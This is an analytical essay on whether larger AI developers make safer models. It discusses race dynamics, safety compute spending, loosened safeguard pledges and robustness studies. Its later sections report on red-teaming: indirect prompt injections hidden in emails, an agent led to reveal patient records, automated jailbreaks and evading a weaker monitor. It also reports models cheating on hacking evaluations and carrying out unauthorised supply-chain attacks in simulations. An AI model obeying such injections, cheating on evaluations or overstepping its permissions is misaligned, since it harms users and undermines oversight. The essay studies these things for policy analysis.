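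The risk resembles that of a large bank, because an AI system's safety depends on the developer continuing to monitor it and fix what goes wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a bank's safe product can become risky overnight because something goes wrong inside the bank, whereas a drug maker's pill generally doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

The number of users matters because a single failure can affect all of them. Suppose 100 developers each serve a million users, and each has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure. On average, a million users suffer a failure each year. If one developer served all 100 million users with the same 1% chance, the average would still be a million, but a failure would affect everyone at once. A hospital whose system fails can send patients to a neighbouring hospital, unless the neighbour relies on the same system. If the large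 developer were more careful and cut its chance of failure to 0.2%, the average would fall to 200,000 users a year, but a single failure could still affect all 100 million.

Many small developers may still fail in the same way, however, if they all build on the same open-weight model and inherit its flaws. A large developer that runs a model on its own machines can also repair it for every user at once, whereas people with downloaded copies have to install the repair themselves.

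The argument from reach applies to any popular system, whatever the size of its model. A cheap, small model that people query a billion times a day could be a greater risk to the economy than a huge one that only a few laboratories use.

### Risks that belong to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that rules about models miss much of what could go wrong at a frontier developer. A foreign government could steal a company's new method for training much more powerful models and use it to train dangerous ones, even if nothing was wrong with any model the company built. An employee could sabotage the systems that the company relies on for safety. Or the company could quietly abolish an internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures.

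Internal use raises a similar difficulty. A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. The danger would then depend on the company's staff and other software as well as on the model. Two models could also be riskier together than apart. One might be a very capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, while an older, weaker model has that knowledge but can't do much with it. If the first could query the second, assessing each model separately would miss the danger.

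If developers unknowingly use a misaligned model inside the company to train its successors or watch for intruders, its faults could also affect every later system. This is more plausible than it was in 2025 because developers now give models a growing share of this work.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe hypothetical cases and don't estimate how likely any of them is. A small developer could also have a valuable secret or a disloyal employee, but the largest developers probably have more secrets worth stealing and stronger unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should generally cover companies rather than particular models, for instance companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

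### Careful companies and outside checks

These arguments hold even if the largest developers are careful. Suppose a large developer has a 0.1% chance each year of a failure that would cost the public $500 billion, and a small one has a 1% chance of a failure that would cost $5 billion. The large developer is one-tenth as likely to fail, but its expected harm is $500 million a year, compared with $50 million for the small one. A government that has enough inspectors for only one of them should probably inspect the large developer, even though it is more careful.

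Someone who believes that resources make models safer can therefore also support special rules for the richest developers. Rose's airline study hints at a connection between the two positions. Profits made no clear difference to safety at the largest airlines, and if that is because the regulator watched them more closely, some of the apparent safety of large companies comes from the inspectors.

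One reason for outside checks is that a company's owners don't bear the full cost of a disaster, because their losses are limited. Another is that outsiders seem to find problems the company has missed. AISI, for example, found universal jailbreaks in systems whose developers had already built and tested safeguards.

Outside testers have their own difficulties. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which makes a high score harder to interpret. Anderljung and colleagues also worried that governments would struggle to hire enough experts. Rules would do little good if inspectors had to rely on the company's interpretation of its own tests.

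### Size as a proxy for danger

The main objection to rules for the largest models is that size is a poor guide to danger. Training compute is the usual measure of size, and Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that it quickly became less useful. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers, along with a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that lawmakers had proposed for identifying dangerous models.

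A model's abilities also depend on how much computing power its user gives it while it works. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance rose "log-linearly" with this computing power, meaning that each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of a limit. Better supporting software can also help. AISI improved the software around one model and matched its earlier performance on a set of hacking tasks while processing about 13% as much text. In both cases, the model can do more with the same training compute.

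Sara Hooker, one of the 2023 paper's 24 authors, published a critique of compute thresholds the following year. The paper had already acknowledged that thresholds become less effective as training methods improve, because developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. If the amount falls by two-thirds each year, a dangerous capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it. Cheaper chips would also let more companies cross the threshold with models that were no longer near the frontier.

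Anderljung and colleagues reply that a threshold can serve as a first filter, to be lowered as methods improve. It exempts small models that are unlikely to be dangerous and identifies others that need a closer look. Training compute is easy to quantify, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A compute threshold also tends to apply to companies that can afford to comply. If a model above the threshold turns out to be harmless, the company has lost only the cost of the tests.

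This reply works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it, which the filter never selects for testing. Regulators could measure dangerous abilities directly instead, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. They also admit that nobody has found a better technical measure than training compute. Their own approach of regulating companies needs no such measure, but it would also miss a dangerous model from a developer with a small budget. They write that they have no very good answer for models that remain dangerous after falling behind the frontier.

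## The case that competition and choices matter more than size

Some people think the public's safety depends more on AI companies' choices and the competition they face than on the size of the companies or their models. Money and chips give a company the means to be careful, but its leaders choose whether to use them, and its competitors affect how far it would fall behind by doing so. If this view is right, a rich company in a close race may take more risks than a poorer one with more time.

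### A race between two companies

An example with invented numbers shows how competition could push companies to skip safety work. Companies A and B are building rival models for a market that will bring in $10 billion of profit. Thorough safety work takes several months. If both companies do it, or neither does, they launch together and earn $5 billion each. If only one skips it, that company launches first and earns $8 billion, and the other earns $2 billion.

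Each company that skips the work adds a 10% chance of a serious accident. An accident would frighten customers and bring new restrictions on the whole industry, costing each company $20 billion. So when either company skips the work, each company's expected costs rise by $2 billion. The table shows expected profits after these costs.

| | B does the safety work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the safety work** | A $5 billion, B $5 billion | A $0, B $6 billion |
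| **A skips it** | A $6 billion, B $0 | A $1 billion, B $1 billion |

If company B does the safety work, company A can raise its profit from $5 billion to $6 billion by skipping it. If B skips it, A also earns more by skipping it, because it makes $1 billion instead of nothing. B faces the same choice, so both skip the work and earn $1 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had done it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or wrong about the danger.

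In this example, skipping the work always gains a company $3 billion in sales. It also costs the company p × L, where p is the added chance of an accident and L is what the company would lose in one. A company that cares only about profit will skip the work whenever p × L is less than $3 billion. But if both skip it, each suffers from the other's risk as well as its own, and ends up 2 × p × L worse off than if both had done the work.

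Making both companies ten times larger wouldn't change their choice if sales and losses grew together, because skipping the work would then gain $30 billion and cost $20 billion. A heavier penalty for accidents would help, since a company that stood to lose $40 billion instead of $20 billion would do the work. A longer lead would also help. If A, at its original size, were so far ahead that skipping the work gained it only $1 billion, the $2 billion risk wouldn't be worth taking. In this example, the choice depends on a company's lead over its nearest rival, not on its total resources.

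The example leaves out people's motives. Leaders who care about the accident's victims might do the work even at a loss, and leaders who don't believe in the danger might skip it even without a rival.

### Signs of a race

Many people inside the companies seem to want everyone to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter asking for a way to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatures later passed 1,300, according to *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). Employees don't set company policy, but their request fits the example because they wanted a joint slowdown rather than asking only their own employers to stop.

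In June, Fortune (2026) called a coordinated pause unlikely because most of the leading developers were in a "high-stakes race" and three were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's behaviour is hard to interpret. On September 12 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve models more slowly. At the time, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) was studying about 11 weeks of the company's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

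In the example, a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown and one that wanted only the good publicity would both go as fast as they could until they got one. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, takes the harsher view. In November it signed a statement that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", according to its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Public statements can't settle whether a company is sincere. What it gives up for safety is better evidence, and computing power is the easiest sacrifice to measure.

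### What Anthropic spends on safety research

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026. AI-led research and development used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two categories may overlap because AI agents can also do safety research.

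In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down. This supports the argument about competition, because Anthropic is connecting its own use of computing power with what its rivals do.

Six per cent of a very large budget is still a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, and 6% of that is about $246 million. That is more than Epoch's estimates for all the research computing of two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, over roughly the same period.

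| Developer | Period | Spending on research computing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all research | 2025 | $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic, safety at 6% | 2025 spending, July 2026 share | $246 million |
| Z.ai, all research | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million |
| MiniMax, all research | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million |

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) takes the Chinese companies' totals from documents that both companies published before selling shares. The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it comes from a news report on what the company spent training its models, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". The calculation also applies one week's share from 2026 to the whole of 2025, when the share might have been higher or lower.

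The comparison with Z.ai depends on the dates. Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025. If it kept up that rate, it spent $366 million over the full year, well above Anthropic's $246 million. The comparison with MiniMax is more reliable. Epoch AI's other figure for MiniMax is $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, or about $189 million a year. This nine-month total is slightly larger than the twelve-month total in the table, which covers the same nine months and three more, so either the two totals measure different things or one of them is wrong.

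Anthropic's sum would be much larger if it were based on more recent spending. In 2025, research took about 60% of the company's computing budget and answering users took the rest. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives computing spending of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which includes the week in July. If research still took about 60%, 6% of the research part would be about $360 million for that quarter.

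### Amounts and shares

The amount spent on safety matters most for discoveries that other developers can use. Finding a method for detecting deception in a model costs about the same for any developer, so Anthropic's $246 million should buy more such discoveries than a smaller developer could afford. If Z.ai had spent 20% of its $216 million on safety, that would have been $43 million, less than a fifth of Anthropic's amount.

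The share of research computing that a company spends on safety may matter more than the amount when safety work has to keep up with the company's own inventions. At 6%, Anthropic spends about $16 on computing for other research for every dollar it spends on safety, while Z.ai, at 20%, would spend $4. The extra research at Anthropic produces new abilities that somebody has to test and control. So the calculation is a good answer to the claim that 6% is a trivial amount of research, but not to the claim that Anthropic should be more cautious.

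Spending on computing is also a rough guide to results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine AI agents carried out a safety research project. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, used about $18,000 of computing and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. Many small developers could afford $18,000 but may lack a model good enough to do the work, or someone to pick the right problem.

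*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a company could make a large difference to safety just by dividing its computing power differently. It uses an economic model of a developer that splits its chips among improving its models' capabilities, safety research and serving customers. In this setup, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk from later, more capable models, so it helps most when the developer does it early.

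Gan assumes that the chance of a catastrophe is 75% if the developer goes at full speed. Moving some chips from customers to early safety research cuts that to 51%. If the chance is instead 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. The developer has the same resources in each case, and new capabilities arrive on the same dates. It could therefore reduce the risk without falling behind its rivals in research, though its customers would get worse service and some might leave.

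These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured for the kind of catastrophe in the model. If developers learned little from extra safety research, moving chips to it would do little good. The calculation does make precise how two equally rich developers can pose very different risks if safety research works.

### What counts as safety work

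A figure such as 6% also depends on what a company counts as safety work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and easier to sell. One company might count all such research as safety work and another none of it, so their figures would differ even if they did the same research.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward a broad definition, because companies may relabel their projects to avoid a limit on capabilities work. They admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition.

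Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic has called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can count the chips and the hours they ran. Checking what the chips were used for takes more judgement, so outsiders can't yet rank developers by the share of computing power they devote to safety, even if every developer publishes that figure.

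### Staff and publications

Estimates of staff numbers are even rougher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, published in March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred. Olson also says that investment in safety jobs looks like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. A headcount has the same problem as a share of computing power. An engineer who guards the servers or builds a filter may do a lot for safety without having "safety" in their job title.

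Publications are a worse guide, because companies choose what to publish. Leading developers rarely share research that makes their best models more capable, since rivals would copy it, but they have less reason to hide safety research. Safety may therefore take up a much larger share of their papers than of their work. A count based on Anthropic's main research page also misses the many safety findings the company puts on a separate website. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers the share of its papers that concern safety even if its work on language models is as careful as anyone else's.

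Each of these measures is weak on its own, so outside reviewers usually combine many indicators, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made a much larger promise than 6%. It announced a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort, spread over four years.

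The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Later that month Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people there who worked on the long-term dangers of AI had left.

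Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, more than 20 times what Z.ai spent in the twelve months they examined. If the reports about the team are right, OpenAI had the chips but its leaders preferred to use them for something else. This is among the best evidence that choices matter, although most of it comes from people who had left the company or wouldn't give their names.

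The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 but no share of what it acquired later. If the company's computing power tripled every year, the total would be 27 times as large by July 2026, and the promised amount would be about 0.7% of it.

### Weaker pledges to pause

Developers have also promised to stop if they can't make a model safe enough. In the example of two companies, a promise to be careful whatever the rival does is the most expensive one to keep, because a company that keeps it earns nothing if its rival isn't careful.

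Anthropic gradually loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, in 2023, allowed the company to relax its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. The third version, in 2026, dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors carried on.

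Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, included this change in a list of criticisms in October 2026. He also criticised Anthropic's second, weaker framework because it contained no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts Amodei's reply that the company needed flexibility. Amodei also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biological questions aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular.

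Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts that these choices were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. Outsiders can't easily check this. For example, if Anthropic delayed a model partly because it lacked the chips to serve it, the delay would be weaker evidence of restraint.

A company has some reason to drop a promise it doesn't expect to keep. If Anthropic would have broken its pledge under pressure, the public is better off knowing in advance. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, and governments and rivals can't rely on a pledge that a company can rewrite as the cost of keeping it rises. Anthropic does keep a public archive of safety goals it has completed or substantially changed, which makes at least some of its revisions easy to find.

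### Clauses about competitors

Several developers reserve the right, in their safety frameworks, to weaken their safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in London, found such reasoning in at least six of the 13 frameworks that existed in October 2025. The table shows the three clearest cases.

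| Developer | Earlier position | Later position, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency (2023) | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures. Must then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | No such clause (2023) | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. Must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully |
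| Google DeepMind | No such clause (2024) | May lower its security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security |

DeepMind had gone further in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted them, but it removed that line in September. The other three companies are less explicit. Meta counts a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe wouldn't happen without that particular model. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon makes a similar comparison with published research and existing tools, which may include rival models.

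Anthropic reasons that its contribution to the danger would be small if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model. OpenAI similarly says that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much good OpenAI's safeguards could do. Safeguards also cost money and annoy harmless users whose questions they block. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, a company might reasonably ask what it gains by keeping its own. Williams and colleagues think fear of losing customers may also be a motive, though none of the frameworks mentions it.

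### How following a competitor can raise the total risk

To use such a clause properly, a company would have to know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't add much risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of this reliably. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't be sure whether Claude Opus 4 had passed one of its thresholds, even though it had full access to the model. It would know much less about a rival's model. Competitors may exaggerate their models' abilities in announcements or keep some safeguards secret, and a company that wants to cut costs has a motive to assume that its rivals' models are dangerous and poorly safeguarded.

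Whether a company's safeguards reduce the total risk depends on what attackers do after being refused. Imagine that 1,000 people ask the company's model for dangerous help and its safeguards stop 99% of them. A rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. If all 990 people who were refused go to the rival, all 1,000 get help and the company's safeguards achieve nothing. But if only half of them go, 505 people get help (10 + 495), compared with 1,000 if the company removed its safeguards.

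Some attackers probably wouldn't switch to the rival's model. They may not know that it is as capable, or they may lack the skill and hardware to run an open-weight model. Attackers can also combine models with different strengths, so a second unguarded model could make even those who already use the first more dangerous.

Other harms grow with the number of users, whatever attackers do. If a model gives bad medical advice or encourages someone's delusions, it harms its ordinary users, and they are no safer if a rival's model has the same problem. The risk of losing control also adds up across models. If two poorly controlled models each have a 1% chance of escaping, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

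Williams and colleagues also worry that if many companies reason like this, one careless developer could set the standard for the whole industry, as the others lower their safeguards to match. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival, but it could keep that promise and still lower its safeguards almost to the rival's level. Standards could also slip gradually. If companies made ten decisions that each raised the total risk by 5%, each might look harmless, but together they would raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

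Courts don't always accept the argument that someone else would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that its own precautions wouldn't have saved the worker, but in some places a court would still hold all five liable. The researchers add that an airline would have trouble persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

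Their analysis covers what the policies allow, not cases in which a company has lowered its safeguards. The clauses may matter little. OpenAI's conditions are demanding on paper, and a company that announced weaker protections might lose more in reputation than it saved. The companies' reasoning also seems sound for a model that is no more useful to an attacker than one already free to download.

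### Competition that raises standards

Competition can also push companies to be more careful, as in the "race to the top" that Anthropic hopes for. In his second essay on slowing AI development, for example, Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says customers sometimes have the same effect. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff and give a company more influence over future rules.

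In the earlier example, a company that did the safety work while its rival skipped it might then earn $4 billion in sales instead of $2 billion, because some customers would wait for the safer product. The rival would gain only $1 billion in sales by skipping the work, less than the $2 billion the added risk would cost it, so the dilemma would disappear. This works only if customers and recruits can tell which company is careful, and they have little evidence besides what the companies publish.

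Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a practice that spread between developers. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and two years later 13 organisations had one. Clauses that make a developer's commitments depend on what competitors do also spread. Anthropic widened its own in October 2024, and within six months OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published frameworks with similar reasoning. The dates don't prove that anyone copied Anthropic, but they do show that developers can adopt similar loopholes as quickly as they adopt safeguards.

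Amodei thinks a company at the frontier has far more influence over its rivals. Mowshowitz objects that staying there also encourages rivals to speed up, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Getting everyone to adopt Anthropic's practices could be worth some acceleration if those practices are nearly enough to make powerful AI safe. But Mowshowitz thinks they are badly inadequate, and that rivals who copied them would be going faster without becoming safe.

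### Making restraint visible

Companies that compete year after year have another way out of the dilemma, because each can punish the other for cheating. Suppose A and B from the earlier example both do their safety work, and each warns that if the other ever skips it, it will skip its own from then on. By cheating, a company would earn $6 billion once instead of $5 billion, and then $1 billion a round instead of $5 billion. Giving up $4 billion in every later round for a single gain of $1 billion is a bad bargain unless the race is likely to end soon. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, cooperation pays when

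5 / (1 − δ) > 6 + δ / (1 − δ)

which is true whenever δ is above 0.2.

But neither company can punish cheating it doesn't see. Larsen and Dean therefore want developers to log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checks them. Competitors could then trust a company that said it was slowing down. Next, the developers would move computing power from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They aren't confident in the details. They also don't think a year would be enough, so they want governments to use that time to prepare something more lasting.

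Disclosure works less well if companies think the race is nearly over. A developer may believe that whoever first builds AI that can improve itself will win for good. It would expect no later rounds in which cheating could lose it money, and a rival that saw it cheating could not respond in time. Deterring such a company would require an immediate penalty, or a law that prevents it from going ahead.

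## Whether models from larger developers do better in safety tests

Attacking a company's models tests their safety more directly than examining its budget and promises. AISI's experts, for example, took ten minutes to break one leading system and over seven hours to break another released six months later.

In both tests, the experts tried to get help with biological misuse. They used an attack that was already public for the first system, but had to invent one for the second. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. It links the improvement to new safeguards at several companies, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules before they answer. Companies were also working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

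### What the breaking times show

AISI doesn't name the developers, but it calls both systems leading ones, so the comparison probably isn't between a rich company and a poor one. The later system may also have benefited from six months of progress across the field.

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about the work of AISI's testing team, compares the latest models from different companies. Some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Protection also varied widely within a single model. The team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get it to answer other harmful requests. Its developer had evidently concentrated on a narrow set of dangers. A company can therefore spend heavily on safeguards and still leave much of its model poorly protected.

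AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that companies put into building and testing them, and that companies also choose which of their products get the best protection. This is good evidence that spending on safeguards makes them stronger, but it doesn't show that large companies always spend the money. The conclusion is also a judgement by people who work closely with developers, rather than a calculation from company accounts. AISI hasn't published what each company spent, so outsiders can't calculate how much longer safeguards resist attack when a company spends more.

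Attackers can also use more resources. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If computers can do the work of expert attackers, a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may not delay a well-equipped attacker for long.

Some of AISI's newer results concern how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software or services that the target relies on. In October AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during the incident disclosed in August. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the richest developers, and their resources didn't prevent this behaviour. But neither result shows that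 a smaller developer's model would have behaved better.

### Capability and resistance to attack

A more capable model might be better at recognising a trick. If so, the companies with the best models would get some safety without paying extra for it. AISI looked for this effect in data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how participants competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. One participant got an AI medical assistant to reveal another patient's records.

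AISI compared each model's resistance to these attacks with its capability, measured by its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in guessing its resistance by only about 5% (√(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.95).

The weak trend favoured the more capable models, but AISI points out that capability can also help an attacker. If a small model monitors a more capable one for dangerous answers, an attacker could hold the conversation in a language or code that only the more capable model understands.

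Gray Swan's later competition gave a similar result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. For example, a marketing email might contain text telling an assistant to mark an urgent message as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't mention it in its final answer to the user.

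Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against more capable models, as measured by GPQA scores (a correlation of −0.31). With only 13 models, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 30% of the time if there were no real connection.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clear exception to the idea that the richest developers make the safest models. Google DeepMind is one of the two developers most likely to have led in computing power at the end of 2025, yet Gemini had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models tested. Kimi K2, from the much smaller Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a similar GPQA score, but attacks on it succeeded only 4.8% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to Google because Gemini did worst in scenarios where the agent operated a computer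 screen, and Kimi couldn't be tested on those. Gemini's rate would still have been the highest without them.

Google's next model seems to have resisted attacks better. When the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. These figures may overstate the improvement, since nobody had designed any of the attacks for Gemini 3 Pro.

Among Anthropic's models, resistance rose with capability. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think that, across companies, the way a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that helped analyse the data, also found no uniform link with capability in its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale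 Red-Teaming Competition*.

Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and AI developers helped sponsor the competition. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, so it is unlikely that anyone deliberately went easy on a sponsor's model. Attackers could see the agent's whole conversation and knew what they had to make it do, so real attackers would probably succeed less often. But a rate of 0.5% still means one success in every 200 attempts.

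### Whether a larger model is safer by itself

Large developers can afford to train larger models. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested whether size alone makes a model harder to attack. It found that size helped only a little when the models had no safety training, and that chance differences in training could matter more than doubling a model's size.

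*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), the fuller study, tested two families of open-weight models. The Pythia models ranged from about 8 million to 12 billion weights and were all trained on the same text, which made it easier to isolate the effect of size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models ranged from 500 million to 14 billion. The researchers trained most of the models to sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. They then added short strings of characters to the text, using a program that searched for the strings most likely to cause a mistake.

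The effect of size depended on the task. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Training against attacks had a much more reliable effect. The researchers attacked a model, added the attacked examples to its training data with the correct labels, trained it again and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models took more computing power to train to a given level of resistance, but they needed fewer examples. That should help a large developer when examples are scarce, such as when people have to write them by hand.

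At every model size in the study, attackers still had the advantage. If attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, more attacks succeeded. The advantage shrank as the models grew, so a large enough model might take more computing power to attack than to defend. But even the largest models tested were small compared with today's frontier models, so this prediction is very uncertain.

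Later studies disagree about the effect of model size. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that the same kind of automated attack worked 33% of the time on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights and 55% of the time on one with 32 billion. Resistance to attack fell less with size in OpenAI's GPT models, and the study concludes that safety training has to increase as models get larger.

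In a test of seven open models, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to be harder to jailbreak, but the trend could easily have been chance (p = 0.12). But attacks succeeded 62% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, and only 31% of the time against a Llama model less than half its size. Adding a reminder to the prompt as a defence reduced the success rate from 50% to 10% on the Mistral model and from 45% to 5% on a Llama model. The researchers tried only 20 attacks on each model and didn't check whether the reminder made the models refuse harmless questions. If the result holds up, a small developer could make its models much harder to jailbreak for almost no money.

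The best evidence that capability does protect models comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They used language models to attack other language models, in more than 600 pairings. An attacker usually succeeded against a target less capable than itself, and its success fell quickly once the target was more capable. They described the relationship with an equation of this form:

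log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (attacker's capability − target's capability)

The variable p is the chance that the attacker gets at least one harmful answer within 25 tries, and capability is measured by scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers estimated a and b from the results. Because b is positive, a more capable target is safer from the same attacker. But if both improve equally, the difference between them stays the same, and so does p.

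Across targets, capability accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest success rate any attacker achieved, compared with about 10% in AISI's data. The difference may be partly because Panfilov and colleagues included some very weak models as well as OpenAI's o3, and a trend is easier to see over a wide range. AISI's data also came from human attackers, who can invent tricks that a language model wouldn't try. The 83% figure also excludes four early Llama models from Meta, which resisted attacks much better than their capability predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training. Later Llama models lost this advantage, even though Meta's resources had not shrunk.

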